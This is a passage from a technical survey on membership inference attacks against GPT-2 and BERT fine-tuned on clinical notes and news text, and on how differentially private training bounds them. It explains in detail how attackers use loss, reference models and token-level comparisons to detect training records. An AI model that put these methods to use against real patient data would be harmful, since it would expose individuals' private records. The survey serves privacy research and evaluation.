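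3. The AUC is the average rank over runs with the note. This equals the average of L × rank over runs without it, so AUC − 1/2 is the average of (L − 1) × (rank − 1/2).
4. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, that average is at most the square root of the average of (L − 1)², times √(1/12).
5. With Poisson sampling, the average of (L − 1)² over the whole run is at most (1 + q²(e^(1/σ²) − 1))^T − 1.

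Together, these steps give

AUC ≤ 1/2 + √(((1 + q²(e^(1/σ²) − 1))^T − 1) / 12).

The last column of the table uses this formula. Its values are within 0.003 of the approximation for the three noisier runs and somewhat higher for the fourth. An attack that scores about 0.5 on the noisiest run is therefore close to the highest possible score, so that result is little evidence of whether the attack is good.

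These ceilings, like the epsilons beside them, assume add-or-remove accounting. If a different note replaces the missing one, μ at most doubles under Dong and colleagues' rule for groups, which raises the ceilings to about 0.53, 0.56, 0.63 and 0.83. The true figures are probably lower, because the two notes usually join different batches and their effects only partly add up.

### Choosing the noise from the attack risk

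If epsilon overstates what attackers can do, a developer who uses it to choose the noise level may add more noise than the intended protection requires. *Optimal Membership Inference Bounds for Adaptive Composition of Sampled Gaussian Mechanisms* (2022) bounds an attacker's advantage directly, without using epsilon, for any sequence of noisy steps on sampled batches. The bound is optimal because an attacker can reach it on a particular sequence of steps.

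Kulynych, Gomez and colleagues (2024), in *Attack-Aware Noise Calibration for Differential Privacy*, extended the idea to the whole trade-off curve. The developer picks an acceptable risk, such as a TPR of at most 10% at an FPR of 1%. A numerical accountant computes the curve for a trial σ, and a binary search finds the smallest σ that meets the target. Each trial takes about half a second, and the whole search about a minute for 10,000 training steps.

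One experiment tested the method by fine-tuning the smallest GPT-2 to classify film reviews as positive or negative, using a differentially private form of LoRA. It trained several models with different amounts of noise and calculated the guaranteed limit on attack TPR for each, both from a single (ε, δ) pair and from the full privacy curve. For the same guaranteed limit, using the full curve allowed a model up to 18.3 percentage points more accurate.

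The gain comes from better accounting, with the same training algorithm. A developer who must meet a fixed epsilon does not benefit from the method. Kulynych and colleagues compared guarantees and did not attack the models. The gain is large when the conventional noise level is high enough to damage the model, and small when the model already learns well.

In simulations with a sampling rate of 0.001 and 10,000 steps, choosing the noise to meet a target advantage reduced σ by a factor of up to 3.5. But advantage doesn't show at which FPR the attacker succeeds. Kulynych and colleagues proved that, for some procedures, allowing an advantage of 0.5 can raise the TPR at 10% FPR by about 30 percentage points compared with the conventional method. The increase can be much smaller for Gaussian noise. Kulynych and colleagues recommend limiting the TPR at a low FPR, which also reduces the noise, though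 by less.

They kept a tiny δ only to guard against procedures that might release a record in full. DP-SGD cannot do that, so its users can work from the curve.

### Attackers who know less

These limits hold even against an attacker who knows every training example but one. An insurer with a single customer's note knows far less, and its uncertainty about the other notes hides whether that note was in the training data, much as added noise does.

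*Why Does Differential Privacy with Large Epsilon Defend Against Practical Membership Inference Attacks?* (Lowy, Li and colleagues, 2024) defines "practical membership privacy" for a weaker attacker, who knows a pool of 2n records and that the model was trained on a random half of them, but not which half. The definition has its own epsilon, which compares the outcomes with and without the target record, averaged over the possible halves. This attacker can correctly guess whether the target was in the training set with probability at most 1 / (1 + e^−ε), where ε is the practical epsilon. The formula is the same as for standard differential privacy, but the practical epsilon is often much smaller.

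The main example uses the exponential mechanism, which picks one option from a list and favours options that fit the data well. In this example, its ordinary epsilon is 7.5, which allows an attack that is right more than 99.9% of the time. For some pools of data, its practical epsilon is 0.1, which limits any attack to being right 52.5% of the time.

The reduction varies greatly with the data. In a simulation with six ordinary data points, an epsilon of about 28.5 became a practical epsilon of 2.14, which still allows an attacker to be right 89% of the time. In another, two points in the pool were extreme outliers. An attacker who knew all the other data could easily spot an outlier, but the practical attacker could not tell which outliers had been used, and an epsilon of 10 became a practical epsilon of 0.123. Lowy and colleagues conclude that similar records are easier to protect, so the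 owner of such data can use a larger epsilon.

This explains why a large epsilon can stop practical attacks, but it does not give a figure for GPT-2. None of the simulations trained a neural network. Those of the exponential mechanism used six data points, because the exact calculation grows exponentially with dataset size. Those of a dataset average with Gaussian noise used 100.

Practical membership privacy can also weaken over repeated releases. An attacker may learn more about the dataset from later releases, so the guarantees from several releases don't add up the way ordinary epsilons do. Lowy and colleagues recommend using their definition to interpret differential privacy, not as a replacement for it.

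### Records that are related to each other

The earlier limits leave out one possible advantage of the weaker attacker. Yeom and colleagues' game assumes that records are independent draws from one population, but Humphries and colleagues object that real training data often breaks this assumption. For example, a hospital trains on its own patients' notes, but an attacker may also want to test notes from other hospitals.

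The limit on an attacker's advantage can fail if being a member also implies coming from a certain hospital. The limit applies to two datasets that differ by one note, but the attacker is then comparing datasets in which every note may differ. The guarantee for k changed records is k times ε, so the relevant ε grows with the size of the dataset. For 15,000 notes and an ε of 0.22, it would be 3,300, which is too large to give a useful limit.

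Humphries and colleagues tested this on six real datasets, using standard attacks that had no extra information about how the records were related. They used a clustering algorithm to split one collection into members and non-members, so that each group contained similar records. In some of these cases the attacks identified members perfectly, even with differentially private training. They also trained on data with a gender or education imbalance, and on patients from a single health region. Attack success was significantly higher than on independent records.

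Humphries and colleagues stress that differential privacy isn't broken, because it still limits how much the model depends on one record. But an attacker who learns that a model reflects one hospital's notes can guess that any note from that hospital was used. This exposes a patient even though removing their note before training would have changed almost nothing. The ceilings for the GPT-2 runs therefore apply to experiments like Jawad and colleagues', which split one dataset into members and non-members, but they can understate the risk from an attacker who knows where the data came from.

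Smaller groups of related notes are easier to account for. For a patient with three notes in the data, Dong and colleagues' rule multiplies μ by three. In the GPT-2 run with the most noise, the approximate AUC ceiling rises only from 0.52 for detecting one note to 0.55 for detecting all three together. In the run with the least noise, it rises from 0.68 to 0.92. The hospital can avoid this weakening of the guarantee by treating all of a patient's notes as one example when it samples and clips, so that epsilon covers the whole patient.

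## How attacks detect training examples in GPT-2 and BERT

The limits on membership inference apply to the best possible attack, which nobody has for GPT-2 or BERT. Real attackers use signals they can compute from the trained model, and most start from the probabilities it gives to the tokens of the text in question.

With GPT-2, the attacker runs the text through the model once, in what is called a forward pass, and records the probability of each token given the tokens before it. This requires the model's weights or an interface that returns token probabilities. Chen, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Window-based Membership Inference Attacks Against Fine-tuned Large Language Models*, note that vLLM, a common program for running language models, can return these probabilities for every token of a prompt.

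### The loss threshold

The simplest attack, from Yeom and colleagues, computes the model's loss on a text, which is the natural logarithm of the perplexity. If the loss is below a threshold, the attacker classifies the text as a training example. This takes one forward pass and no second model.

Loss is an imperfect sign of membership because it also depends on how predictable a text is. A routine note saying that the patient is stable and should return in three months gets a low loss from any model that knows clinical language. A note about a rare drug reaction can get a high loss even after the model has trained on it. In Jawad and colleagues' three-epoch run without privacy, the loss on members was only about 0.4 lower than on non-members. Two notes can easily differ by more than that because one is more predictable.

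The loss attack is weakest at low false positive rates, because the texts with the lowest losses are mostly easy ones, whether or not they are members. *Powerful Training-Free Membership Inference Against Fine-Tuned Autoregressive Language Models* (Ilić, Stanojević and Cvejoski, 2026) tests the attack on the smallest GPT-2, fine-tuned for three epochs on 10,000 news passages. The attack had an AUC of 0.742 but caught only 2.0% of members at a 1% false positive rate.

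Several attacks are meant to correct for a text's difficulty using only the target model. The zlib attack divides the loss by how well a standard compression program can shrink the text. Min-K%++ uses only the least likely tokens and compares each one's log probability with those of all the other tokens the model could have predicted there. In Ilić and colleagues' three GPT-2 tests, zlib's AUC was within 0.01 of the loss attack's, and Min-K%++'s was lower each time.

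In *Membership Inference Attacks against Language Models via Neighbourhood Comparison*, Mattern, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2023) alter a few words of a text at a time and check whether the model assigns the original a much higher probability than the altered copies. If a text is simply easy to predict, its altered copies usually are too, so a large gap suggests that the model memorised the original. The attack needs about 101 forward passes per text.

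### The likelihood ratio against a reference model

A reference model gives a more direct estimate of how hard a text is. For GPT-2, the attacker can download the public version from before fine-tuning and use it as the reference. The score is the reference model's loss minus the target model's loss, which equals the log-likelihood ratio divided by the number of tokens.

Here are two invented notes:

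| Note | In the training data? | Loss before fine-tuning | Loss after fine-tuning | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Routine follow-up | No | 2.9 | 1.7 | 1.2 |
| Rare drug reaction | Yes | 4.6 | 2.4 | 2.2 |

The loss attack ranks the routine note as the more likely member because its loss is 1.7, lower than the drug-reaction note's 2.4. The ratio attack correctly ranks the drug-reaction note higher because the loss on that note fell further.

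The loss on the routine note also fell, although the model never trained on it, because fine-tuning taught the model how clinical notes are generally written. The threshold for the drop in loss therefore has to be well above zero. In Jawad and colleagues' three-epoch run, the typical drop implied by the perplexities was about 1.5 for non-members and 1.9 for members.

Some versions divide the two losses instead of subtracting them. In the example, the ratio is 0.59 for the routine note and 0.52 for the drug-reaction note, and the lower value again points to the member. The two versions can give different results because the same drop in loss lowers the ratio more when the text was easy to predict to begin with. Chen and colleagues tried both on Pythia-2.8B, an open model with 2.8 billion parameters. Dividing gave an AUC 0.005 to 0.068 higher than subtracting on all six synthetic datasets.

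### Why attacks on BERT average over masks

Because BERT gives probabilities only for hidden tokens, the attacker must choose which ones to hide, and the choice can matter more than membership.

Suppose a note has 100 tokens, of which 80 are easy, with a loss of 0.1 each, and 20 are hard, with a loss of 5 each. The average loss is 1.08. If the attacker hides 15 tokens at random, about three will be hard. A mask that hides one hard token gives an average loss of 0.43, and a mask that hides five gives 1.73. Averaging over many masks brings the estimate close to 1.08. In practice, each token's loss also depends on which other tokens are hidden, which is another reason to average. Using the same masks on the target and reference models removes more of the randomness.

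Mireshghallah, Goyal and colleagues (2022), in *Quantifying Privacy Risks of Masked Language Models Using Membership Inference Attacks*, built a ratio attack this way. They treat BERT as if it defined a probability for each text s:

p(s) = e^(−E(s)) / Z.

The energy E(s) comes from averaging BERT's predictions over many masks, and Z makes the probabilities of all texts add up to 1. Nobody can compute Z, because it is a sum over every possible text. But the logarithm of the ratio between the reference and target models' probabilities is

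E(s, target) − E(s, reference) + constant.

The two Z values appear only in a constant that is the same for every text. This constant shifts the threshold without changing the ranking, so the attacker can ignore it.

On ClinicalBERT models, which are versions of BERT trained on medical notes, the ratio attack had an AUC of 0.90, against 0.66 for the loss attack. Mireshghallah (2023), *Auditing and Mitigating Safety Risks in Large Language Models*, reports that at a 10% false positive rate, the ratio attack caught 79.2% of training set members and the loss attack caught 15.6%. The ratio attack used PubMedBERT, a biomedical version of BERT, as its reference model. Ordinary BERT worked almost as well, with an AUC of 0.88 and 71.5% of members caught, so the attacker doesn't need a specialised medical model.

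Jagannatha and colleagues' earlier loss-based attack on masked models did little better than guessing, which could have meant either that masked models memorise less than models like GPT-2 or that the attack was too weak. The ratio attack's results show that the earlier attack's weakness was at least a large part of the reason. A false positive rate of 10% is lenient, though, since it means 1,500 false alarms among 15,000 non-members.

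### Self-prompt calibration

The public GPT-2 is an imperfect reference because it hasn't learned the style of the private data. A model trained on similar notes would be better, but an attacker may not have any. Fu, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Practical Membership Inference Attacks against Fine-tuned Large Language Models via Self-prompt Calibration*, get around this by having the target model write them:

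1. Prompt the fine-tuned model to generate many texts.
2. Fine-tune a fresh copy of the public model on those texts. This copy becomes the reference.
3. Use another language model to write paraphrases of the text in question.
4. Under the target model, compare the text's probability with the average for its paraphrases. Do the same under the reference model.
5. Score the text by the difference between the two comparisons.

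The reference model learns the general style of the private data, which helps cancel out the improvement that members and non-members share. But if the target model reproduces memorised passages, the reference model will learn those too, and the signal will weaken. The attack also needs about 42 forward passes per text, on top of training the reference model.

The extra work doesn't always improve detection. In Ilić and colleagues' GPT-2 tests, self-prompt calibration detected more members than the plain reference attack at a 1% false positive rate on all three datasets. In Jawad and colleagues' test on clinical notes, self-prompt calibration had an AUC of 0.623, slightly below the ratio attack's 0.644. Chen and colleagues found that the two performed about equally on Pythia-2.8B.

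### Attacks that compare token by token

All the averages above mix informative tokens with uninformative ones. Ilić and colleagues use the gradient to explain why some tokens are more informative than others. When a model trains on a token to which it gives probability p, the gradient pushes up that token's score in proportion to 1 − p. The push is 0.05 for a token at probability 0.95 and 0.98 for a token at 0.02. Training on a text therefore leaves the clearest traces on the tokens the model predicts badly.

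Fine-tuning the smallest GPT-2 on Wikipedia text moved the correct token up the model's ranking more often for members than for non-members. The gap was larger at positions where the model's top guess was wrong (69% versus 52%) than where it was right (32% versus 28%).

Three recent attacks use this token-level detail. They all compare the target with a reference model and need only two forward passes per text. This invented fragment of a member's note shows what each one computes:

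| Token | Probability before fine-tuning | Probability after fine-tuning | Change in log probability | Top guess right? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| return | 0.60 | 0.80 | +0.29 | Yes |
| in | 0.90 | 0.95 | +0.05 | Yes |
| three | 0.10 | 0.16 | +0.47 | No |
| months | 0.85 | 0.90 | +0.06 | Yes |
| for | 0.20 | 0.15 | −0.29 | No |
| review | 0.05 | 0.09 | +0.59 | No |

Jawad and colleagues' hard-token attack takes the tokens with the lowest probabilities under the target model and computes the fraction that became more likely. Of the lowest three here, "review" and "three" became more likely and "for" became less likely, so the score is 2/3. On a full note, the attack uses the lowest 20% of tokens, with a minimum of 20 and a maximum of 30.

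Chen and colleagues' window-based attack slides a window along the text and checks whether the total log probability inside it rose. With a window of two tokens, the fragment has five windows. The total rose in four of them and fell only in "months for", so the score is 4/5. The full attack averages this score over ten window sizes from 2 to 40 tokens.

EZ-MIA, from Ilić and colleagues, uses only the positions where the target model's top prediction is wrong. It divides the total increase in log probability at those positions by the total decrease. With increases of 0.47 and 0.59 and a single decrease of 0.29, the score is about 3.7. Because of the division, large swings in both directions don't by themselves give a text a high score.

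Chen and colleagues give a reason for counting whether losses rise or fall instead of averaging the size of the changes. They compared token losses on members and non-members after fine-tuning Pythia-2.8B on synthetic school lessons. The average improvement was 0.393 for members and 0.331 for non-members. But a few tokens improved enormously in both groups, mainly terms that appear throughout the dataset, and these can dominate a text's average. The two groups differed most clearly on tokens that fine-tuning had made harder to predict, where losses rose less for members. Voting counts large and small improvements equally, so one common term can't dominate the result. On average across their datasets, the window-based attack reached an AUC of 0.835 with voting and 0.728 with averaged window totals.

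An experiment by Jawad and colleagues helps separate the benefits of counting and of choosing hard tokens. On GPT-2 and clinical notes, the ratio attack's AUC was 0.644. Counting how many tokens improved, out of all tokens, gave 0.685, and the standard hard-token attack gave 0.698. So most of the gain in AUC came from counting. Choosing hard tokens mattered more at a 1% false positive rate, where it raised the share of members caught from 2.7% to 5.2%.

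The choice of reference model matters more when an attack compares models token by token. When Jawad and colleagues replaced the original GPT-2 with DistilGPT-2, a smaller related model that splits text into the same tokens, the AUC fell only to 0.667. With a reference from the Qwen family, which splits text differently, the AUC was 0.600 and the attack detected no members at a 1% false positive rate.

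Text length also affects how well attacks work. On Pythia-2.8B, the window-based attack's AUC rose from 0.606 on 64-token passages to 0.833 on 512-token passages. When lengths vary, EZ-MIA tends to miss long members and wrongly flag short non-members. In a test on the largest GPT-2, the members it missed averaged 430 tokens, against 354 for all members, and the non-members it wrongly flagged averaged only 94. Hospital notes vary a lot in length, so an attacker would probably need separate thresholds for short and long ones.

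### Scores without differential privacy

Ilić and colleagues ran six attacks on the smallest GPT-2 after ordinary fine-tuning. They trained each model on 10,000 passages of 128 tokens for up to three epochs and kept the version with the lowest loss on separate validation texts. AG News and XSum are collections of news text.

| Attack | WikiText AUC | WikiText TPR at 1% FPR | AG News AUC | AG News TPR at 1% FPR | XSum AUC | XSum TPR at 1% FPR |
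|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loss | 0.725 | 4.1% | 0.742 | 2.0% | 0.742 | 5.5% |
| Zlib | 0.735 | 5.3% | 0.740 | 2.0% | 0.743 | 5.6% |
| Min-K%++ | 0.688 | 2.7% | 0.709 | 2.4% | 0.682 | 4.2% |
| Reference loss | 0.810 | 5.2% | 0.773 | 2.0% | 0.961 | 14.7% |
| Self-prompt calibration | 0.899 | 17.5% | 0.879 | 18.1% | 0.927 | 31.4% |
| EZ-MIA | 0.984 | 66.3% | 0.950 | 39.4% | 0.993 | 82.6% |

On XSum, the reference attack has a higher AUC than self-prompt calibration but detects fewer than half as many training examples at a 1% false positive rate. At a 0.1% false positive rate, EZ-MIA detects 14.0% of training examples on WikiText, 9.8% on AG News and 33.1% on XSum.

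In Jawad and colleagues' main experiments, which trained GPT-2 for one epoch on texts of up to 512 tokens, the scores were much lower. One dataset had 15,000 clinical notes and the other had 79,057 synthetic ones.

| Attack | Clinical notes AUC | Clinical notes TPR at 1% FPR | Synthetic notes AUC | Synthetic notes TPR at 1% FPR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loss | 0.624 | 2.2% | 0.535 | 1.3% |
| Ratio | 0.644 | 2.0% | 0.533 | 1.2% |
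| Self-prompt calibration | 0.623 | 1.5% | 0.545 | 0.9% |
| Hard-token | 0.698 | 5.2% | 0.568 | 1.8% |
| Window-based | 0.712 | 6.7% | 0.577 | 2.0% |
| EZ-MIA | 0.713 | 5.6% | 0.574 | 2.4% |

The attacks' AUC rises with more training. After three epochs on the clinical notes, it was 0.768 for the loss attack, 0.794 for the ratio attack and 0.820 for the hard-token attack. The AUC also depends on the kind of text. After one epoch on film reviews, EZ-MIA had an AUC of 0.942.

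GPT-2 can also seem to leak nothing even without privacy protection. When Chen and colleagues fine-tuned it on the synthetic school lessons, the ratio attack and the window-based attack both had an AUC of 0.505. They attribute this to small models memorising little of a complex dataset. Model size can't be the whole explanation, since Ilić and colleagues' attacks worked very well on the smallest GPT-2 with the same number of training texts. A near-chance score is therefore evidence that differential privacy protects the model only if the same attack worked on the same training setup without it.

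Scores also vary between training runs. Jawad and colleagues repeated one experiment on a 600-million-parameter Qwen model with different random seeds. The hard-token attack's AUC was 0.884 in the first run and about 0.828 in the other two. That difference is larger than many of the gaps between attacks, although the ranking of the five attacks they compared stayed the same.

### Full fine-tuning and LoRA

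Ilić and colleagues also fine-tuned the smallest GPT-2 on the same XSum data in two ways. With full fine-tuning, EZ-MIA had a TPR of 82.6% at 1% FPR. With LoRA, the TPR was 1.5%, barely above guessing, and the AUC fell from 0.993 to 0.553. The pattern was the same for the largest GPT-2, with a TPR of 98.6% for full fine-tuning and 7.7% for LoRA.

LoRA changes the model only through small added matrices, so it has less room to store details of individual texts. But the comparison used the same learning rate and number of epochs without checking that the models had learned the task equally well, so some of the drop may be because the LoRA model learned less. The comparison also covers only one LoRA setup, with matrices of rank 16.

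### Attacks on gradients and attention

An attacker who has the weights can also use the model's internal computations. A gradient attack computes the gradient of the loss on the text and uses the gradient's length as the signal. Training tends to shrink the gradients of texts that the model has fitted, so members should have shorter gradients than similar non-members. In an attention attack, the attacker records how much weight the model gives to other tokens when it processes each one, and looks for patterns that differ between members and non-members. These patterns have no obvious threshold, so the attacker usually has to train a classifier on texts whose membership is already known. Jawad and colleagues mention a related attack, LUMIA, which uses the model's hidden states, the vectors that its layers compute for each token. Text difficulty can also cause errors in these attacks, because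 an unusual text may have a long gradient even if the model trained on it.

### What clipping and noise reduce

Each attack depends on a different trace of the text's own training, and clipping and noise make that trace smaller or harder to see.

| Attack | What clipping and noise reduce |
|---|---|
| Loss | The gap in loss between members and non-members |
| Ratio, for GPT-2 or BERT | The extra drop in loss on members, beyond the drop on similar texts |
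| Neighbourhood and self-prompt calibration | How far a member's probability stands out from those of its variants |
| Hard-token | The extra share of hard tokens that became more likely for members |
| Window-based | The extra share of windows that improved for members |
| EZ-MIA | Members' higher ratio of increases to decreases at wrongly predicted tokens |
| Gradient and attention | The difference in gradient length or attention pattern between members and non-members |

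Clipping limits how much a text can lower its own loss. In one step of plain gradient descent with learning rate η and batch size L, a text whose gradient has length G lowers its own loss by about ηG²/L. If clipping shortens the gradient to length C, the drop is only about ηCG/L. With G = 10 and C = 1, clipping reduces the drop to a tenth of its original size. Clipping usually most affects texts with many surprising tokens, because they tend to have long gradients. These texts also give token-level attacks the most evidence of membership.

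Noise changes the same loss by a random amount with a standard deviation of ησCG/L. In a single step, the text therefore changes its own loss by 1/σ times that standard deviation. In Jawad and colleagues' run with the least noise, this ratio was about 2.5.

Noise builds up over the whole run, but each note appears in only a few batches, so its total contribution along its own gradient is at most about 0.07 standard deviations of the accumulated noise (0.75 against 10.6). This gives an attacker who has only the finished model an AUC of roughly 0.52. The upper bound for the same run is higher, about 0.7, because it also covers attackers who saw every noisy step.

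## Attack success against GPT-2 at different epsilon levels

Three groups of researchers have fine-tuned GPT-2 at several epsilon levels and attacked each resulting model. Within each experiment the AUC barely changed with epsilon, but it was about 0.50 on clinical notes, 0.58 on news articles and 0.36 on hospital records turned into prose. The AUC should be 0.50 if a model leaks no information about membership, so the other two values need an explanation.

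### Clinical notes at ε = 0.22 to 6.37

Jawad and colleagues ran the loss, ratio and hard-token attacks on their four private GPT-2 models and on a fifth trained on the same three-epoch schedule without differential privacy.

| ε | Hard-token AUC | Loss AUC | Ratio AUC | Perplexity, members | Perplexity, held-out notes | Learning kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | – | – | – | 51.9 | 52.3 | 0% |
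| No privacy | 0.820 | 0.768 | 0.794 | 7.7 | 11.9 | 100% |
| 6.37 | 0.509 | 0.504 | 0.492 | 26.6 | 26.7 | 45% |
| 2.84 | 0.502 | 0.504 | 0.492 | 28.3 | 28.4 | 41% |
| 0.79 | 0.509 | 0.505 | 0.494 | 30.4 | 30.5 | 36% |
| 0.22 | 0.502 | 0.506 | 0.492 | 33.1 | 33.2 | 31% |

Ordinary fine-tuning lowered the loss on held-out notes by 1.48. The last column, calculated from the perplexities, gives the share of that drop that each private model achieved.

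Against every private model, attack AUC is within 0.01 of the 0.5 expected from random guessing, with no trend across ε. The hard-token attack does as well at ε = 0.79 as at 6.37, and worse at the level in between. If an attack's scores are unrelated to membership, the standard error of its AUC is √((m + n + 1) / (12mn)) for m members and n non-members. With 15,000 of each, that is about 0.003, so the experiment could have detected a leak that raised the AUC to 0.52, but not one that raised it to 0.503.

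Only the run at ε = 6.37 is a meaningful test of the attacks, because in the three noisier runs even a perfect attack could not have scored above about 0.57. At ε = 6.37 the limit is about 0.7, and the best attack scored 0.509. The sweep left out the window-based attack and EZ-MIA, which beat the hard-token attack on some datasets.

Leakage must return somewhere between ε = 6.37 and training without differential privacy, but the sweep has no run in that range. The sweep also can't separate the effects of clipping and noise, because the non-private run used neither. A run with per-example clipping and no noise would show how much of the drop from 0.82 comes from clipping alone.

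Model quality, unlike the AUC, changes with epsilon. Differential privacy removes 55% of the learning at the loosest setting, and tightening epsilon from 6.37 to 0.22 removes only another 14 percentage points. A developer who cared only about these three attacks would choose the loosest setting. The reason to choose a smaller epsilon is its stronger guarantee against untried attacks.

The gap in perplexity between members and held-out notes, 4.2 after ordinary fine-tuning, shrinks to 0.1 in every private run.

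### A run at ε = 100 with more noise

Jawad and colleagues also ran an experiment with a looser privacy target (ε = 100), a clipping norm of 100, a batch size of 8 and one epoch. They call it preliminary and did not do full privacy accounting for it. It included Qwen-3-0.6B, a newer model with 600 million parameters. The AUCs are for the hard-token attack.

| Fine-tuning data | Model | AUC without privacy | AUC at ε = 100 |
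|---|---|---|---|
| Clinical notes | GPT-2 | 0.698 | 0.511 |
| Clinical notes | Qwen-3-0.6B | 0.884 | 0.500 |
| Synthetic notes | GPT-2 | 0.568 | 0.501 |
| Synthetic notes | Qwen-3-0.6B | 0.731 | 0.496 |

The run at ε = 100 probably had far more noise than the run at ε = 6.37, so its result doesn't show that ε = 100 generally stops membership inference. At these batch sizes, a target of ε = 100 needs a noise multiplier σ of roughly 0.1 to 0.2, depending on the accountant. The noise on each coordinate of the summed gradient then has a standard deviation σC of 10 to 20, compared with 0.4 in the run at ε = 6.37. The larger batch in the ε = 100 run halves this ratio after averaging, which still leaves at least 12 times as much noise on each parameter.

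The accountant allows so little noise relative to C because it assumes that an example's gradient can have a length of 100. A note with a gradient of length 5 passes through the clipping unchanged, and the noise along that gradient's direction is 2 to 4 times as large as the gradient itself. The note's protection is therefore closer to that of a run with σ between 2 and 4. If most notes have gradients much shorter than 100, the near-chance scores reflect heavy noise and are weak evidence of how well ε = 100 protects notes under a sensible clipping norm.

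The damage to the models fits this explanation. Jawad and colleagues showed each model trained on synthetic notes three solved examples, then tested it on four sets of medical and biology questions.

| Questions | Guessing | GPT-2 before | GPT-2 fine-tuned | GPT-2 at ε = 100 | Qwen before | Qwen fine-tuned | Qwen at ε = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MedMCQA | 25% | 24.3% | 29.2% | 26.5% | 42.2% | 28.9% | 28.9% |
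| Clinical Knowledge | 25% | 23.0% | 26.4% | 24.5% | 57.4% | 26.8% | 21.5% |
| College Biology | 25% | 25.7% | 29.3% | 23.6% | 61.8% | 25.7% | 25.7% |
| PubMedQA | 33% | 48.2% | 48.0% | 32.4% | 65.8% | 55.8% | 46.2% |

On the first three sets, GPT-2 scores at most about four points above guessing, so private training has little room to lower its accuracy. The drop on Clinical Knowledge is five questions out of 265. PubMedQA, whose questions have three possible answers, is more informative. Private training lowered GPT-2's accuracy there from 48.0% to about the guessing level.

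Qwen lost most of its accuracy to ordinary fine-tuning. Its Clinical Knowledge score fell from 57.4% to 26.8% without any privacy, and private training lowered it by another five points. The original model was better than both the fine-tuned and private models on every test, which comparing only those two would not show.

### News articles and GPT-2 XL

Du, Liu and Cao (2025), in *Can Differentially Private Fine-tuning LLMs Protect Against Privacy Attacks?*, compared full fine-tuning, LoRA, prefix-tuning and P-tuning on GPT-2 XL, the largest GPT-2 model. Prefix-tuning freezes the model and trains extra vectors that each layer treats as if they came from additional tokens at the start of the text. P-tuning also trains artificial tokens, but adds them only at the input and produces them with a small extra network.

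For the membership test, training used 10,000 articles from the AG News training set and ran for up to ten epochs with early stopping. The non-members were 1,000 articles from the test set. The private runs used DP-Adam, and the attack was self-prompt calibration.

| Method | AUC without privacy | AUC with privacy | Model quality with privacy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full fine-tuning | 0.978 | about 0.58 | Among the best |
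| LoRA | above 0.80 | about 0.58 | Among the best |
| P-tuning | about 0.60 | about 0.58 | Worse than LoRA |
| Prefix-tuning | about 0.60 | about 0.58 | Far worse than the others |

Lowering epsilon further hardly changed the AUC. Du and colleagues suggest that a little noise is already enough to hide the signals the attack relies on.

The measure of model quality was perplexity on WikiText-2, a set of Wikipedia articles. Without differential privacy, all the methods came close to full fine-tuning, and LoRA matched it. With privacy, perplexity rose for every method as epsilon fell. At the same epsilon, GPT-2 XL still did better than the smallest GPT-2 with every method except prefix-tuning, where it did worse.

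Du and colleagues attribute the collapse of prefix-tuning to its small number of trained parameters, which they think the noise affects more. This is doubtful, because DP-SGD adds the same noise to each trained parameter however many there are. Prefix-tuning also trains more parameters than LoRA if LoRA covers only the attention layers' input matrices, the usual default for GPT-2. In GPT-2 XL, prefix-tuning with 30 artificial tokens, 48 layers, two vectors per layer and 1,600 parameters per vector trains about 4.6 million parameters, while LoRA at their rank of 8 trains about 2.5 million. A likelier cause is that every prefix vector affects the model's predictions for every token, so the same amount of noise does more harm in prefix-tuning. Du and colleagues did not test either explanation.

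Another test measured how well the models memorised a canary, a sentence containing an eight-character code. About 92 copies of it made up 0.25% of the training texts. Each model generated 1,000 candidate endings, and the true code was ranked among them by its loss. The exposure score is log₂(1,000) minus log₂ of the rank, so its maximum is about 10. Full fine-tuning and LoRA reached the maximum without differential privacy, and exposure fell sharply even at ε = 50. Smaller epsilons reduced it only a little more.

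The formal guarantee does not explain that result. It covers one training example, and for 92 copies of the same sentence epsilon rises to 92 × 50, or 4,600, which is too large to give meaningful protection. Clipping and noise evidently made memorisation harder in practice, even for repeated text.

### Is the score of 0.58 leakage?

Du and colleagues note that ε = 1 limits an attack's success rate to 73%. Since 0.58 is well below that, they suggest that current attacks may be too weak to exploit what private models leak. But 73% is the limit for the worst procedure that satisfies ε = 1. The limit on AUC is 0.575 for one release with Gaussian noise at ε = 1 and δ = 0.00001. It can be even lower for training on small random batches, such as 0.531 for Jawad and colleagues' run at ε = 0.79.

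A score of 0.58 at ε = 1 is about as high as any attack could get, and may be above the limit. To reach the limit, an attacker would have to see every noisy gradient and know all the other training articles, but the attacker in this experiment sees only the finished model's outputs. The limit could be as high as 0.65 if a different article takes each non-member's place in the training data, but an ordinary attack should score far below that too.

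At ε = 10 the limit is much higher, so a real leak could produce an AUC of 0.58. That leak should then shrink as epsilon falls towards 1, but the measured AUC hardly changes.

Chance could account for perhaps 0.02 of the 0.08 by which a score of 0.58 exceeds 0.50. All the models share the same 1,000 non-members for comparison, so an unlucky draw would shift all the scores in the same direction and look like a plateau. But the standard error is only about 0.01 with 10,000 members and 1,000 non-members, and it would be 0.013 even if the attack scored only 1,000 of the members. A score of 0.58 is therefore at least six standard errors above 0.50.

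The rest is most likely due to a difference between the two sets of articles. Members and non-members came from different portions of AG News, which may not be equally easy to predict. A small difference would be enough. If the scores in both groups are normally distributed with the same spread, an AUC of 0.58 means the average member scores only 0.29 standard deviations above the average non-member.

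The results without privacy also suggest that the data set a floor on attack scores. Prefix-tuning and P-tuning scored about 0.60 on both GPT-2 XL and GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters. With privacy, all four methods scored about 0.58, although they train very different parts of the model. A floor set by the data would produce this pattern, whereas leakage would have to be nearly equal across four methods and many epsilons to do so.

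Two features of the experiment are less likely to explain the plateau. The 1,000 non-members were also the evaluation set. If training was stopped based on performance on them, the model would fit them unusually well, which would lower the AUC. If the privacy guarantee was weaker than the stated epsilon, for example because of shuffled batches, the AUC could exceed the limit, but it should still fall as the noise increases.

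If the floor is about 0.58, full fine-tuning falls from 0.978 to a score that indicates roughly no leakage. The 0.60 for prefix-tuning without differential privacy would also indicate almost no leakage, a stronger result for that method than Du and colleagues claim.

### Hospital records and scores near 0.36

Khadangi, Sartipi and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Differentially Private Fine-Tuning of LLMs via Reinforcement Learning*, tried to improve private training by adjusting the clipping norms and noise multiplier as it runs. A small neural network learns by trial and error how to set them, and its reward is the language model's improvement per unit of epsilon used.

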